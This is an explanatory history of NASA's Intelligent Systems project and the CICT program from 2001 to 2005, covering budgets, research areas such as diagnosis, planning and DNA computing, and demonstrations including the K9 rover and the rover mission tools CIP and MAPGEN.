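# NASA's Intelligent Systems Project and the CICT Program, 2001 to 2005

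## What was the Intelligent Systems project, and how was it run and paid for?

The Intelligent Systems project was NASA's main coordinated investment in artificial intelligence in the early 2000s. It funded research on software that plans and diagnoses a mission's activities, the division of work between people and machines, methods for interpreting very large data sets, and algorithms for unconventional computers. Staff at NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley ran the project. It began as a separate program and in 2001 became one of four projects in a larger one, Computing, Information and Communications Technology (CICT), which NASA later moved to its Exploration Systems organization.

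In NASA's terms, a program, such as CICT, is a large effort with its own office and budget. A project is one of a program's main parts, an element is a research area within a project, and a task is a single funded piece of research, the smallest unit that outside reviewers judged. NASA did not always use these terms consistently. In 2003 it was still inviting proposals for the "Intelligent Systems Program", more than a year after the program had become a project.

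### The case for the project

Daniel Cooke, a computer science professor at Texas Tech University, managed Intelligent Systems while it was still a separate program. In his 2001 paper *An Overview of NASA's Intelligent Systems Program*, Cooke gave three reasons for the program: communication delays on distant missions, more data than scientists could analyze, and the limits of computers in space.

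A radio signal takes roughly three to twenty-two minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the two planets are in their orbits, so nobody on Earth can steer a rover there in real time. Engineers had traditionally tried to predict every event a spacecraft might meet and program a response to each. When something unforeseen happened, controllers on the ground took over. Cooke thought this arrangement too fragile for exploration, where surprises are common and help from Earth arrives late. He wanted software that could reason from general principles about situations its programmers had never listed, and that could handle more uncertainty than Remote Agent, the AI software NASA had tried out on its Deep Space One probe. Astronauts on Mars would need such software too, because they could not rely on mission control minute by minute. Their computers would have to take over much of the scheduling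 and monitoring that people on Earth had always done.

NASA was already collecting and storing data far faster than anyone could study it. Earth-observing satellites alone sent nearly two terabytes a day, and engineers also had large stores of vehicle maintenance records. Commercial data-mining tools were of limited use because they were designed for databases, and most of NASA's data sat in plain files, each with a description of its own format at the top. Cooke wanted methods that would find patterns and also help scientists get from observations to theories, and perhaps shrink a huge data set to a short algorithm that could reproduce it.

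Computers in space must be small and light, use little power and survive radiation. Cooke looked to quantum and molecular computing to meet these requirements. This is the weakest of his three arguments, because no usable machine of either kind existed and the program did not intend to build one. It would fund algorithms and programming languages that NASA could use on such machines "if and when they become available", which would not help a spacecraft that had to fly with ordinary chips.

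Cooke also feared that the market would pull computer science toward small, safe improvements, because companies could by then sell the results of computing research almost at once. He thought theoretical computer science had no organized community of experimenters, which made it hard to chart progress or convince anybody that a theoretical result mattered. He proposed that NASA supply hard applications to take the place of experiments. These would give theorists demanding tests and get them working on NASA's problems.

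Cooke did not expect a good test to be enough to get an idea into use. NASA grades a technology's maturity by its technology readiness level (TRL), from 1, where researchers know only the basic principles, to 9, where the technology has been proven in flight. Theorists usually stop near the bottom of that scale, but Cooke wanted them to stay with the software engineers who carried an idea further. As a precedent, he cited Los Alamos sending the physicist Richard Feynman to Oak Ridge during World War II to explain the theory behind the atomic bomb to the engineers building its production plants. The engineers then found and corrected serious faults in their designs.

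The proposal is attractive, but a mission is a poor experiment in one respect, because a flight team chooses software to get a job done and seldom tests a rival method under the same conditions. Success then shows that a method can work, but not whether something simpler would have done as well. Cooke did not address this. He was also a manager making the case for his own program, and some of his claims need discounting. He called it the first coherent national initiative focused on computer science, which overlooks the Strategic Computing Initiative that the Pentagon's research agency had started in 1983. His account of Ames is more useful. He wrote that the center had shifted its focus from aeronautics to computer science within four years, and he hoped NASA would advance computing as it had advanced aeronautics in the previous century.

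### From separate program to part of CICT

Intelligent Systems did not stay separate for long. In February 2001, under guidance from the White House budget office, NASA consolidated it with other research on computing and communications. CICT began work that October, the first month of the government's fiscal year 2002. Its purpose, as Hardman and Tu (2002), in *Computing, Information and Communications Technology (CICT) Website*, described it, was to meet NASA's own needs where commercial products were not likely to. The four projects and their goals, in the version that NASA's *Welcome to CICT* (2002) gave to the public, were these:

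- Intelligent Systems: adaptive software and tools that work together with people on NASA's missions.
- Computing, Networking and Information Systems: easy access to NASA's computers, instruments and data, wherever they are, through a shared network or "grid".
- Space Communications: fast delivery of data from spacecraft, aircraft and ground stations directly to the people who use it.
- Information Technology Strategic Research: an incubator for risky, long-range ideas in computing, biotechnology and nanotechnology, which other projects could then take over.

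CICT's projects overlapped. Strategic Research, for example, had its own work on intelligent controls and diagnostics, which could just as well have gone to Intelligent Systems. An AI system from CICT therefore did not necessarily come from the Intelligent Systems project.

NASA planned Intelligent Systems as the first half of a longer effort. The project would develop separate components and apply each on its own. If enough of them progressed, a successor called Systems Autonomy would start in fiscal 2005 and take on the harder job of combining them into complete systems. Both projects were to put some of their technology into missions along the way so that researchers would learn early what mission teams needed.

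### Who managed what

CICT belonged to the Aerospace Technology Enterprise, the part of NASA headquarters that then managed aeronautics, launch technology and general-purpose research. NASA (2002) listed Samuel Venneri as the associate administrator in charge. CICT shared a budget heading, or "theme", with two other programs, one on managing risk in complex systems and one on new spacecraft concepts and instruments. From fiscal 2004, the theme was called Mission and Science Measurement Technology.

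NASA's budget request for fiscal 2004 placed the management of CICT at headquarters in Washington, but the program manager, Eugene Tu, and the program office were at Ames. Headquarters probably had authority over money and direction while Ames ran the program day to day, a common arrangement at NASA. Other centers also took part in CICT, including Glenn, Goddard, Johnson and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. NASA's *FY 2004 Budget Data*, which describes the major activities of each center, lists Intelligent Systems by name only under Ames.

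Who managed the project after Cooke is less clear. NASA's February 2003 call for research proposals listed Joseph Coughlan as the contact for questions about the research but did not give his title, so he may or may not have been the project's manager.

### The budget

NASA budgeted $63.8 million for Intelligent Systems in fiscal 2002 and $79.6 million in 2003, a rise of 25 percent, and it requested $82.2 million for 2004. The further 3 percent rise in the 2004 request is an effect of new accounting rules. The table shows this by comparing the project with its parent theme, for which NASA also calculated the 2003 budget under the new rules. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

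| | 2002, old rules | 2003, old rules | 2003, full cost (estimate) | 2004, full cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Systems | 63.8 | 79.6 | no estimate | 82.2 |
| Parent theme | 276.1 | 274.9 | 434.3 | 438.4 |

Until fiscal 2004, a project's budget at NASA covered little beyond its direct research spending. The salaries of civil servants, their travel and the upkeep of buildings came out of other accounts, so that to a project manager they were free. Under full cost, which NASA's *Full Cost Budgeting* explains at length, the agency charges all of this to the projects. A project's full cost is the sum of three amounts:

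- direct costs, which now include the salaries of the civil servants who work on the project and its use of shared services such as information technology and workshops;
- a share of its center's general overhead, which NASA divides up by the number of civil servants and on-site contractors on each project;
- a share of the cost of headquarters, in proportion to the project's direct costs.

A project at Ames thus began to pay toward the center's fire protection, legal office and library. For 2004, Ames expected $129 million in general overhead and $173 million in shared services, out of $407 million for the center's own staff, travel, services and overhead.

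The change raised the theme's 2003 budget by 58 percent, from $274.9 million to an estimated $434.3 million, without funding any more research. Measured by the same rules in both years, the 2004 request was only $4 million, or 0.9 percent, above the 2003 budget, according to NASA's *Aerospace Technology (Crosscutting Technologies)* and the summary tables in NASA's *President's FY 2004 Budget Request* (2003). The 2004 request included $233 million for CICT, a little over a third of it for Intelligent Systems.

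No such comparison exists for the project alone. NASA said it could not recalculate earlier budgets because the old cost categories do not match the new ones, and the Congressional Research Service also advised caution with the 2004 figures. Still, the money available for research in Intelligent Systems more likely fell than rose in the 2004 request. The project's budget rose by only $2.6 million in the year when NASA added salaries and overhead to it. Research spending could have held steady only if those additions came to 3 percent or less, and across the theme they averaged 58 percent. That average does not give the exact amount for the project, because a project that sends much of its money to universities carries less overhead than one staffed by civil servants, and NASA may also have moved work between projects.

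The 2002 figure comes from the operating plan that NASA agreed with Congress late that year, and is close to what the project actually had. The figures for 2003 and 2004 are the amounts the president requested.

### How the money reached researchers

NASA awarded part of the budget through open competition, using NASA Research Announcements (NRAs), which are calls for proposals that set out research areas and let applicants suggest the work. On February 28, 2003, Ames gave notice of an NRA for Intelligent Systems, NRA2-38169, with responses due April 11. NASA's *Presolicitation Notice* (2003) listed five areas: automated reasoning, human-centered computing, intelligent data understanding, revolutionary computing and evolvable systems. The first four match the elements in Cooke's overview, where automated reasoning was called autonomous systems. Evolvable systems, which usually means hardware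 and software that adapt by a process modeled on natural evolution, was an addition.

Companies, universities, nonprofit organizations and US government agencies could all apply. Foreign organizations could join with no exchange of funds, so they paid for their own share of the work. Government laboratories therefore competed with universities, and awards under the NRA did not always go to academics.

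NASA wanted basic research, and it asked for "truly novel approaches" to its future problems rather than refinements of existing techniques. This follows from Cooke's worry about a field drifting into small improvements. But the project was also supposed to get technology into missions within a few years, and the preference for novelty made that harder. A novel approach starts at the bottom of the TRL scale, and a mission team with a launch date has good reason to prefer a refinement of something it already trusts.

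NASA did not state in the notice the total funding, the expected number of awards or how the money would be divided between its own laboratories and outside researchers. The budget figures do not separate the two either. The published finances therefore cannot show how far Intelligent Systems created the outside community of theorists that Cooke had in mind, and how far it supported staff already at Ames.

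### The Ames division with the same name

The project was a source of money and is easy to confuse with the Intelligent Systems Division at Ames, a department that took that name later. NASA described the division as about 300 people who did research in four areas of computer science for missions across the agency. Its staff could draw on several budgets at once. For example, according to a description NASA had online in October 2004, one such research division contributed to three of CICT's four projects and to the separate program on complex systems, and did other work for space science and the space shuttle. By then CICT belonged to Exploration Systems.

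The division outlived the project by many years. According to NASA's *Intelligent Systems Division*, its current work includes software that lets a group of spacecraft operate as a single system. The shared name mainly causes confusion about credit. In a report from the mid-2000s, NASA presented the planning software EUROPA and the diagnostic software Livingstone as the division's work, but that doesn't show which budget paid for them.

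## What did the research areas try to do, and what work did they fund?

The project's four elements go back at least to March 2000, when NASA announced that it would invite proposals in those areas. Ames researchers often had several sponsors at once, so only some of the best-known systems in these fields can safely be credited to the project.

### Automated reasoning

Cooke compared condition-response programming, the usual practice of writing a reaction to each foreseen event, to raising a child on a list of prohibitions, such as never hitting back and never throwing rocks. Eventually the child meets a situation that is not on the list, and then a general principle about how to treat people works better. Similarly, a machine with 20 parts, each of which can either work or fail, has 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible combinations, too many for anyone to write a response to each. In model-based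 reasoning, an engineer describes the 20 parts and the software works out how any combination would behave.

In a simple example of diagnosis, a fuel line runs from a tank through a main valve and then splits into branches A and B, each with its own valve and flow meter. Only the valves and meters can fail, and the software has just commanded all three valves to open.

1. The software uses its model to predict that both meters will show flow.
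2. It compares the prediction with the readings, and finds that both meters read zero.
3. It searches for faults that would produce these readings. A stuck main valve would do it. So would one fault in each branch, in either the valve or the meter, which gives four possible pairs.
4. It picks the explanation with the fewest faults, the stuck main valve.

If only meter A had read zero, the flow in branch B would have ruled out a fault in the main valve. That would leave two possible single faults, a stuck valve or a broken meter in branch A. The software would need another test to tell them apart, such as firing the engine on that branch and checking whether the spacecraft sped up.

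Counting faults is a shortcut for estimating probability. If each part fails independently one time in a thousand, the stuck main valve is about 250 times as likely as the four pairs combined. But if the main valve fails only one time in ten million, the pairs are the better guess.

Livingstone, the diagnostic software from Ames, works by comparing predicted and observed conditions in this way. According to NASA's *Autonomous Systems and Robotics* (2004), a bibliography of recent research, it flew on Deep Space One in 1999 as part of Remote Agent, and engineers then used it for two experimental reusable launch vehicles, the X-34 and X-37. The 1999 flight came before the March 2000 notice, so the project probably did not contribute to the original Livingstone.

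Livingstone could reason only about separate states such as "open" or "low". A pressure sensor gives a number, so engineers had to write monitoring software to turn numbers into states, and that software could become very complicated. The problem is worse on a rover, whose readings change continuously with the ground under it. Leiner (2002), in *RIACS FY2002 Annual Report*, described work on "hybrid" diagnosis, which handles uncertain, continuous quantities. A group of universities ran RIACS, the Research Institute for Advanced Computer Science, at Ames.

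In constraint-based planning, the user states the limits a schedule must respect, and the software works out how much freedom those limits leave. The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, for instance, had enough solar power for driving only during about four hours around noon, according to the 2003–2004 issue of NASA's *Intelligence Report*. Suppose this window runs from 10:00 to 14:00, and a rover has to measure a rock, starting no earlier than 9:30, then drive, and then take pictures before an orbiter passes overhead at 15:00.

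| Activity | Length | Earliest start | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the rock | 90 minutes | 9:30 | 10:30 |
| Drive | 2 hours | 11:00 | 12:00 |
| Take pictures | 30 minutes | 13:00 | 14:30 |

The software finds the start times by passing each limit along the chain. The measurement cannot end before 11:00, so the drive cannot start before then, and the drive must start by noon to finish inside its window. Because the plan holds ranges of times, it still works after a small delay. If the scientists ask for a second 90-minute measurement before the drive, the earliest start for driving becomes 12:30, and the software can reject the plan at once. The extra measurement fits after the drive, but only if every activity starts as early as possible.

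EUROPA, a constraint-based planner in use at Ames, had many applications. Leiner listed observation schedules for an airborne observatory and plans for groups of Earth satellites. Researchers were also building it into what became MAPGEN, a planning tool for the Spirit and Opportunity rovers. The tool was "mixed-initiative", meaning that mission staff and software built the plan together. Mistakes were serious because a rover that could not carry out its instructions shut down until the next command cycle, when staff sent instructions and received results. That usually meant losing a Martian day on a mission that NASA had planned to last about 90.

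The project deserves only partial credit for these planners. RIACS had a language for plans with alternative branches, the Contingent Rover Language, and extended it to work with a version of EUROPA. Leiner reported that the result was serving as the command language for a set of Intelligent Systems demonstrations, so the project at least used it. The evidence linking the project to MAPGEN is weaker. Coughlan (2005), in *NASA Intelligent Systems Project*, credited the project's human-centered computing with supporting a shared data and planning system for the two rovers, a description that fits MAPGEN but also other rover tools.

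Slides that NASA (2002) prepared for a lecture at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute provide more direct evidence for two less famous pieces of work. One is program synthesis, in which an engineer states what a program must do and an automated reasoner produces the code and a proof that the code is correct. The software then turns the proof into documents that help people certify the program. Researchers demonstrated this on aircraft guidance and control software in 2001. Intelligent Systems took up the work, which led to its use in a Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) project on mission software.

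The other is a flight control system for damaged aircraft. NASA had reviewed ten accidents and incidents that killed more than 1,100 people, and found that the crews had usually lost the controls on the tail while the engines and flaps still worked. The new system used a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the connections between many simple units, to adapt to the aircraft's changed behavior. It then used the remaining controls in unusual ways, such as moving both ailerons together to raise or lower the nose, or running the engines at different power to turn. Unlike diagnosis software, it largely skipped the step of working out what had broken. In simulations it improved handling after severe failures, though only within a reduced range of flight conditions. NASA named Intelligent Systems as one of three efforts involved in funding and planning flight tests on an F-15 and a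 C-17.

### Human-centered computing

Cooke called the software that would take over mission control's work on Mars "mission ops in a box". The element was to decide which jobs the software should do. Cooke wanted to give machines the routine reasoning and keep people for discovery, which depends on connecting ideas that seem unrelated. He saw this as the next step in a long history in which machines had taken over physical labor and then some routine mental work, as tax software does. In a call for proposals, NASA described the aim more broadly as designing entire work environments for teams of people and networks of machines, which would require better models of human attention and memory.

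Cooke's division of work has a weakness. Routine work also keeps people informed, so someone who never monitors a system may not understand it when the automation breaks down. Bernd Lorenz and colleagues studied this problem in a 2002 experiment that NASA included in its bibliography, though the project may not have paid for it. Operators ran a simulated system for controlling a spacecraft's atmosphere, with one of three levels of help. At the lowest level, a computerized guide helped them find faults. At the middle level, the software diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. At the highest level, it also made the repair unless the operator objected. The help failed completely in a tenth of the trials.

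While the automation worked, it made diagnosis faster and more accurate. When it failed, operators took longer to identify faults, and to the researchers' surprise the decline was worse at the middle level of automation than at the highest. Operators who did not have to make repairs had used the time to study the faults. This partly supports Cooke. A crew can safely hand over a lot of work, as long as its members use the time they gain to understand the system.

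Designers also need to know how people really work, and written procedures are a poor guide to that. To study it, RIACS researchers used a simulation language called Brahms. Each person in a Brahms model has a location, a set of beliefs and a list of activities, with the conditions that start each one. As the simulation runs, people move around, talk and interrupt one job for another. A person who is not in the room when something changes does not learn of it until somebody tells them. The researchers modeled chores as small as replacing a urine receptacle. The written procedure is a short list of steps, but a crew member may also have to leave another job, look for the part and wait for a colleague to move out of the way. A modeler who has observed the work closely enough to know about these delays can include them in the simulation, which can then show where a software assistant would save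 time.

The Mobile Agents team used the same approach in the field. It ran Brahms agents live, on computers that moved with people and robots, to support astronauts working outside. The 2004–2005 issue of NASA's *Intelligence Report* described the result as a communications system for people and robots doing complex tasks together. The researchers tested it at the Mars Desert Research Station in Utah, where they could simulate life and work on Mars. A desert test can expose practical failures, such as a lost radio link, that a simulation omits unless someone thinks to include them.

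Leiner placed this research under human-centered computing. That heading matches the element's name, but RIACS also used it for one of its own research areas, so the heading does not show who funded the work.

### Intelligent data understanding

Earth satellites sent NASA nearly two terabytes of data a day, or about 23 megabytes per second. Cooke described the element's task as turning data into information through data mining, then turning information into theories through knowledge discovery. The theories should then lead to action that improves the care of the world's resources. Machine learning is a way to do both data mining and knowledge discovery with less human help, although Cooke placed it between discovery and action.

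Suppose a satellite records the brightness of farmland in several colors. Mining could turn the readings into a map of where crops are growing late. Discovery could connect the late growth with a dry winter, and farmers could then irrigate earlier after the next dry winter.

Getting from information to theory is the hard step. A program can easily find quantities that rise and fall together, but some will do so by chance. A thousand unrelated series of measurements form 499,500 pairs, so a test that wrongly passes only one pair in a thousand will still produce about 500 false discoveries. Scientists have to check the candidates against new data and ask whether a physical cause is plausible. Cooke's aim of helping scientists build theories was therefore more realistic than aiming for a fully automatic system.

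His most ambitious idea was to shrink a data set to a short algorithm. Kepler's third law illustrates this. If a planet's average distance from the Sun is *a*, measured in units of Earth's distance, and its year lasts *T* Earth years, then *T*² = *a*³. Mars is 1.52 times as far from the Sun as Earth, so its year should last about 1.88 Earth years, and it does. This equation can replace a table of planetary years, and astronomers also learn something from it about how planets move.

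To reproduce real measurements exactly, however, a computer must also store the small differences between the formula and the observations. Most of these differences are noise, but some are important. Irregularities in the motion of Uranus, for example, led astronomers to Neptune. A method that compresses data by discarding the differences might therefore discard evidence of something new. It is also mathematically impossible for any program to find the shortest description of every data set, so researchers have to decide in advance what kinds of pattern to look for.

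NASA hoped to keep this research close to real problems by pairing computer scientists with Earth scientists. In *Intelligent Systems NRA is now available*, Griffin (2003) passed on to Earth science colleagues a March 2003 email from a NASA data specialist. The specialist explained that the project's lead researchers were generally academics in computing, and that partners in the Earth sciences would give them difficult problems and help move the results into missions. The main product Coughlan credited to the element was a set of components for an Earth observation system that could model and analyze satellite data automatically.

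### Revolutionary computing

Cooke thought the greatest benefit of quantum and molecular computing might be new ways of describing computation, which researchers could study without building the machines. A researcher who approached a problem with an unconventional machine in mind might find a fast method where only slow ones were known, and that method might run on an ordinary computer. This justifies the element better than the promise of future hardware does, because NASA could have immediately used a method that ran on ordinary computers. But Cooke gave no example of a problem solved this way.

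NASA helped fund a molecular computation at the University of Southern California, in the group of Leonard Adleman, who had first computed with DNA in 1994. In 2002 Braich, Chelyapov and colleagues reported in *Solution of a 20-Variable 3-SAT Problem on a DNA Computer* that they had used DNA to solve a logic problem with 20 unknowns, each either true or false. The answer had to satisfy 24 conditions. The first, for instance, required that unknown 3 be false, unknown 16 be false, or unknown 18 be true. There were 1,048,576 possible assignments, and the researchers had designed the problem so that exactly one satisfied all 24 conditions. The largest problem of this kind previously solved with molecules had nine unknowns and 512 possible assignments.

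The computation went as follows:

1. The researchers designed two short DNA sequences for each unknown, one for true and one for false, each 15 bases long. Joining one sequence for each of the 20 unknowns gave a strand of 300 bases that represented one complete assignment.
2. They made strands for every possible assignment, about 300 trillion molecules in all, or nearly 300 million copies of each.
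3. For each clause they filled a glass tube with gel containing DNA probes. A probe binds to a strand with the matching sequence. The first tube's probes caught any strand with "3 false", "16 false" or "18 true".
4. An electric field pulled the strands through the first tube. Those that satisfied the clause stuck to the probes, and the rest passed through into the waste.
5. The researchers heated the tube to release the strands it had caught, and the field carried them into the next tube, which they kept cold. They repeated this for all 24 clauses, at about four hours each.
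6. They copied the surviving strands chemically and tested whether each unknown was true or false. The result matched the known answer.

Braich and colleagues estimated that a correct strand had about an 87 percent chance of surviving each separation step, which leaves only about 4 percent after 24 steps. They had started with enough copies to make up for the losses. They thought the same method could handle about 30 unknowns, or considerably more if they made fresh copies along the way.

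JPL's *Using Nature's Toolbox, a DNA Computer Solves a Complex Problem* presented parallelism as the method's great advantage, because the time it needs grows only linearly while the time on a conventional computer grows exponentially. This comparison is correct about time but omits the amount of DNA needed, since each additional unknown doubles the number of different strands. For 100 unknowns, a single copy of every strand would weigh about a million metric tons. An ordinary computer of 2002 could also have checked all the assignments in the 20-variable problem within seconds, while the DNA computation took four days in the gel. Braich and colleagues concluded that they had no reason to be optimistic about molecular computers competing with electronic ones on such problems without a technical breakthrough. They saw more promise in using DNA to control chemical and biological systems.

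JPL reported that grants from JPL and Ames had partly supported the work under CICT. That support alone does not make the work an Intelligent Systems result, and building and running a machine does not fit the element well. The funding more likely came from CICT's Strategic Research project.

### Evolvable systems, and where revolutionary computing went

The best-known Ames work on evolvable systems, the fifth area in the 2003 call, was an antenna for Space Technology 5, a mission of three miniature satellites. Jason Lohn's group designed it with an evolutionary algorithm, described in the 2003–2004 *Intelligence Report*. Each candidate antenna has an artificial chromosome, a list of values that specify how its wires branch and how long and thick they are. The program starts with a random population, usually of 50 to 1,000 designs, and scores each on its simulated performance. It makes new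 designs by combining parts of two good ones or by changing a few values at random, then scores these and repeats, typically for 100 to 1,000 generations.

The group simulated the antenna as if it were mounted on the spacecraft, since nearby metal changes how an antenna performs and human designers find this hard to allow for. The result looked like a ball of unwound paper clips. According to the later issue of NASA's magazine, it outperformed an antenna that engineers had designed conventionally to the same requirements. Bruce Blevins, whose laboratory at New Mexico State University built the antenna, estimated that a person would need 12 years to work through 100,000 designs, while one processor would need five days. This comparison overstates the computer's advantage, because an experienced designer would never consider most of those designs, so the antenna's good performance is better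 evidence for the method.

The project may not have paid for this work either. By April 2002, six months after CICT began, NASA listed both evolvable systems and revolutionary computing as parts of Strategic Research. Yet the Intelligent Systems call still included both in early 2003. The email that Griffin forwarded about the same call named only the other three areas as major. NASA's budget request for fiscal 2004 also listed three elements under Intelligent Systems and put new models of computing in another CICT project. Most probably, revolutionary computing moved to Strategic Research soon after NASA formed CICT, and the 2003 call covered both projects under the older name.

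## What did the project's three main demonstrations show?

In December 2005, at a meeting of the American Geophysical Union in San Francisco, Coughlan listed three milestones the project had completed. A robot had placed an instrument on a distant surface within a single command cycle. A shared data and planning system had supported the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. The project had produced key parts of a system for observing the land by satellite. Coughlan wrote that these technologies were now available for future missions, but he gave no measurements in the abstract and did not name the robot or the software. Most of the evidence comes from the teams that built the technologies. "Available" also meant different things, since the robot had worked in tests on Earth, while mission staff were already using the rover tools every day.

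### Reaching a rock in one command cycle

To examine a rock closely, a rover has to drive up to it and hold an instrument against it. Spirit and Opportunity typically needed three command cycles for this, each a Martian day long, because people on Earth had to study new images before the next risky move. The project aimed for at least a threefold improvement over the baseline.

The test vehicle was K9, a six-wheeled, solar-powered rover that Ames and JPL had built together. It weighed 65 kilograms and carried a microscopic camera on its arm. In a news release, NASA (2003) put the cost of the K9 work at about $1 million a year, which Intelligent Systems shared with the agency's Mars Technology Program. The project therefore shares credit for K9 with that program. Even the full $1 million would have been just over 1 percent of the project's 2003 budget.

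Ames tested the K9 rover in a yard built for about $74,000 to resemble Mars, with a dry lakebed and an impact crater. It later used a granite quarry because the area around Ames had too much vegetation. *Instrument Deployment for Mars Rovers* (Pedersen, Bualat and colleagues, 2003) describes an earlier version of K9 that navigated by dead reckoning, estimating its position from its own movements. The errors grow with distance, so this method was not accurate enough for reaching small targets on several rocks. For a demonstration at Ames in October 2004, the team gave K9 a way to track the rocks.

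Scientists on the ground first chose points on several rocks in K9's images and ranked them. Planning software then calculated which rocks the rover could visit with the time and energy it was likely to have. After that, K9 operated without human control.

Pedersen, Deans and colleagues explained how the rover's software kept track of a target. After each meter of driving, the software compared new images from a pair of cameras with the previous pair. It found hundreds or thousands of distinctive points in each image and could match 25 to 50 percent of them. Typically 1 to 3 percent of the matches were wrong, but even a few wrong matches can ruin an estimate of how the rover has moved. The software therefore picked three matches at random, calculated the movement they implied, and counted how many of the other matches agreed to within 3 centimeters. It did this 100 times, kept the movement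 that the most matches agreed with, and refined it using all of those matches.

A hundred tries were more than enough. If 3 percent of the matches are wrong, three chosen at random are all correct 91 percent of the time. Even if half were wrong, the chance that all 100 tries included a bad match would be less than two in a million.

The tracking error was typically about 1 millimeter per meter of driving. *Mission planning and target tracking for autonomous instrument placement* (Pedersen, Smith and colleagues, 2005) states that future missions would need to reach a target up to 10 meters away to within 1 centimeter. Tracking error alone could add up to that much over 10 meters, so K9 made a correction when it arrived. It built a three-dimensional model of the rock from its close-up cameras, then shifted and turned the earlier model, made at the start of the drive, until the two matched.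 This showed where the scientists' chosen point was in the new view.

The rover still had to decide whether the point was safe to touch. At its highest magnification, the microscope worked only a few millimeters from the surface, and a bump or an edge could damage it. The software fitted a flat plane to the patch of rock that the tool would cover. It rejected the patch for any of four reasons:

- The surface was tilted too far from the camera's line of sight.
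- It was too rough on average.
- A single bump or hole was too large.
- The cameras had captured too little of its shape.

The software tried the chosen point first and then points farther and farther away. Pedersen and colleagues noted that each rock would have needed an extra command cycle without this check. The nearest safe point may not be the one a geologist wants to examine, for instance if the feature of interest is a narrow crack. Once the software had found a safe point, the arm moved the microscope toward the rock until contact switches on the instrument closed.

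The ground planner also wrote alternatives into the plan, so K9 could switch to another goal if it lost sight of a rock behind an obstacle or used more energy than expected on the way. NASA also described diagnostic software that could respond to a fault in the rover, for example by backing the rover up when a wheel spun. The prepared alternatives were useful but covered only anticipated failures, while Cooke had hoped for software that could handle situations nobody had listed.

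In the October test, K9 took measurements from at least four rocks, scattered over an area 10 meters across, in one command cycle that lasted less than a day.

| Rover | Setting | Command cycles | Rocks reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sojourner, 1997 | Mars | 3 to 5 | 1 |
| Spirit and Opportunity | Mars | 3 | 1 |
| K9, October 2004 | Ames | 1 | at least 4 |

One rock in one cycle would have met the threefold target exactly. Spirit would have needed about 12 cycles for four rocks, so K9 far exceeded the target. Pedersen and colleagues called the improvement tenfold, which is fair when measured by rocks per cycle.

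It is less certain that K9 could have done the same on Mars. The comparison is between a test on Earth, with engineers close by, and an actual mission whose staff had good reason to be cautious with a rover they could not repair. Pedersen and colleagues also did not give a success rate for the October test, so it is unclear whether K9 reached four rocks on most attempts or only on its best one. The figure of 1 millimeter per meter is for tracking and does not measure how far the microscope ended up from the chosen point. *Autonomous Rover Traverse and Precise Arm Placement on Remotely Designated Targets* describes separate rover software that placed an instrument within 2 to 3 centimeters of a target chosen 10 to 20 meters away.

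Time and computing power were further obstacles. A cycle of "less than a day" might not have fit into the roughly four hours Spirit and Opportunity had for driving. K9's computer was a 1.2-gigahertz laptop, according to Pedersen, Smith and colleagues (2005), in *Multi-Target Single Cycle Instrument Placement*. The processors on Spirit and Opportunity ran at about 20 megahertz, a sixtieth of that speed. Pedersen's team acknowledged that they still had to validate the system and move it to computers like those used on spacecraft.

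They also estimated that it would raise the scientific productivity of the Mars Science Laboratory, a larger rover that NASA then planned to launch in 2009, by at least 30 percent. That is far less than tenfold, but the two figures are compatible because reaching a rock is only part of the job. The new rover was to spend five Martian days or more analyzing each rock it studied in depth. If the approach took three days and the analysis five, each rock would take eight days. Cutting the approach to one day would reduce the total to six, so the rover could study a third more rocks in the same time.

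Pedersen and colleagues thought the greater benefit would come from a change in strategy. A rover that could take a quick close look at many rocks would be more likely to choose the right ones for its long analyses. That is plausible, especially in a search for rare traces of microscopic life, but the October test did not measure this benefit.

At the time, the Mars Science Laboratory was still planned to place instruments the way Spirit and Opportunity did, though the mission was considering some of K9's components. *Autonomous Instrument Placement for Mars Exploration Rovers* describes AutoPlace, software that let a rover of Spirit's type plan its own arm movements. Many of AutoPlace's algorithms came from existing software, and nothing connects it with K9.

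The same team wrote software that did go straight into a Mars mission. A microscope keeps only a thin layer in focus, so scientists photograph an uneven rock from several distances. The software aligned these photographs and combined the sharpest parts into a single picture. Aligning them was hard because raised and sunken areas shift by different amounts as the camera moves, and in early versions features seemed to grow or shrink. The team fixed this by estimating the shift at each point, correcting the image, and repeating the process on the remaining error. The scientists in charge of the microscopes on Spirit and Opportunity used the software in their daily work. It was probably much easier to adopt than the driving software because it ran on Earth, where a mistake could not damage a rover.

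### Information tools for the Mars rovers

The best match for the second milestone is the Collaborative Information Portal (CIP), which Ames and JPL developed for Spirit and Opportunity. *Accessing Information on the Mars Exploration Rovers Mission*, an abstract for the same December 2005 meeting, was about CIP. CIP dealt mainly with data and schedules, so "planning" probably refers to MAPGEN as well. Coughlan wrote only that human-centered computing had "supported" the system, so it is unclear how much of any of these tools the project paid for.

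The mission's staff needed help keeping track of time. A Martian day lasts about 24 hours and 39 minutes, so a person working to a rover's clock starts about 39 minutes later each day. Someone who starts at 9:00 one morning will start after 1:30 in the afternoon a week later, and will be back to starting at about 9:00 in the morning after about 37 days. Spirit and Opportunity were on opposite sides of the planet, so noon for one was close to midnight for the other. About 240 people had to keep up with this, and their schedules came from many sources and changed constantly.

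According to Mak and Walton's *The Collaborative Information Portal and NASA's Mars Exploration Rover Mission*, staff used CIP to look up who was working and what was due to happen, download data and images from the rovers, receive messages sent to the whole team, and check the time in various zones on Mars and Earth. They could also subscribe to new data instead of repeatedly searching for it. CIP worked in mission control and over the internet, and a scientist with a laptop had the same access to data as a flight director at a workstation. Remote access became more important when the mission outlasted its planned 90 days and the scientists returned to their own institutions.

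There is little doubt that mission staff used CIP. Joan Walton, who helped lead its development, told NASA that almost everyone on the mission did. George Chen, flight director for Spirit, said he could not imagine doing such a mission without something like it. One chair of the group that planned the rovers' science also supported it in a letter from the Astrogeology Program (2004) in Flagstaff, Arizona. These sources were not neutral, since the letter backed CIP for a NASA software award and the other two remarks appeared in the magazine of the Ames division that built it. JPL's rover project gave stronger evidence when it paid to keep CIP and MAPGEN for the extended mission, because its staff had by then used both for months and knew what they would lose without them.

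NASA Ames later reported that CIP, MAPGEN and a third program, the Science Activities Planner, together had no critical failures in more than 600 Martian days of operations. Ames did not define "critical", but operational use over that period is a much harder test than a demonstration.

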